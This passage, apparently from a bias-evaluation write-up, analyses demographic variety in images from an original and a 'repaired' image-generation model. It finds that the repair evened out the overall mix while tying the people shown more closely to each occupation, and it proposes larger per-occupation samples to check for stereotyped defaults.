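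Small batches explain only part of this. If the repaired model had drawn from its overall mix for every prompt, 16 images would have contained about seven combinations on average. They contained 4.62, so different occupations still produced different, narrower mixes. The same calculation for the original model gives between five and six, closer to the 4.48 it produced. The repair therefore seems to have made the overall mix more even partly by making the people shown depend more on the occupation, as stereotyping does.

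A tester should record this as a pass for the overall mix and a fail for variety within prompts. The next step is to generate at least 100 images for the narrowest occupations and check whether each job now has its own default demographic.
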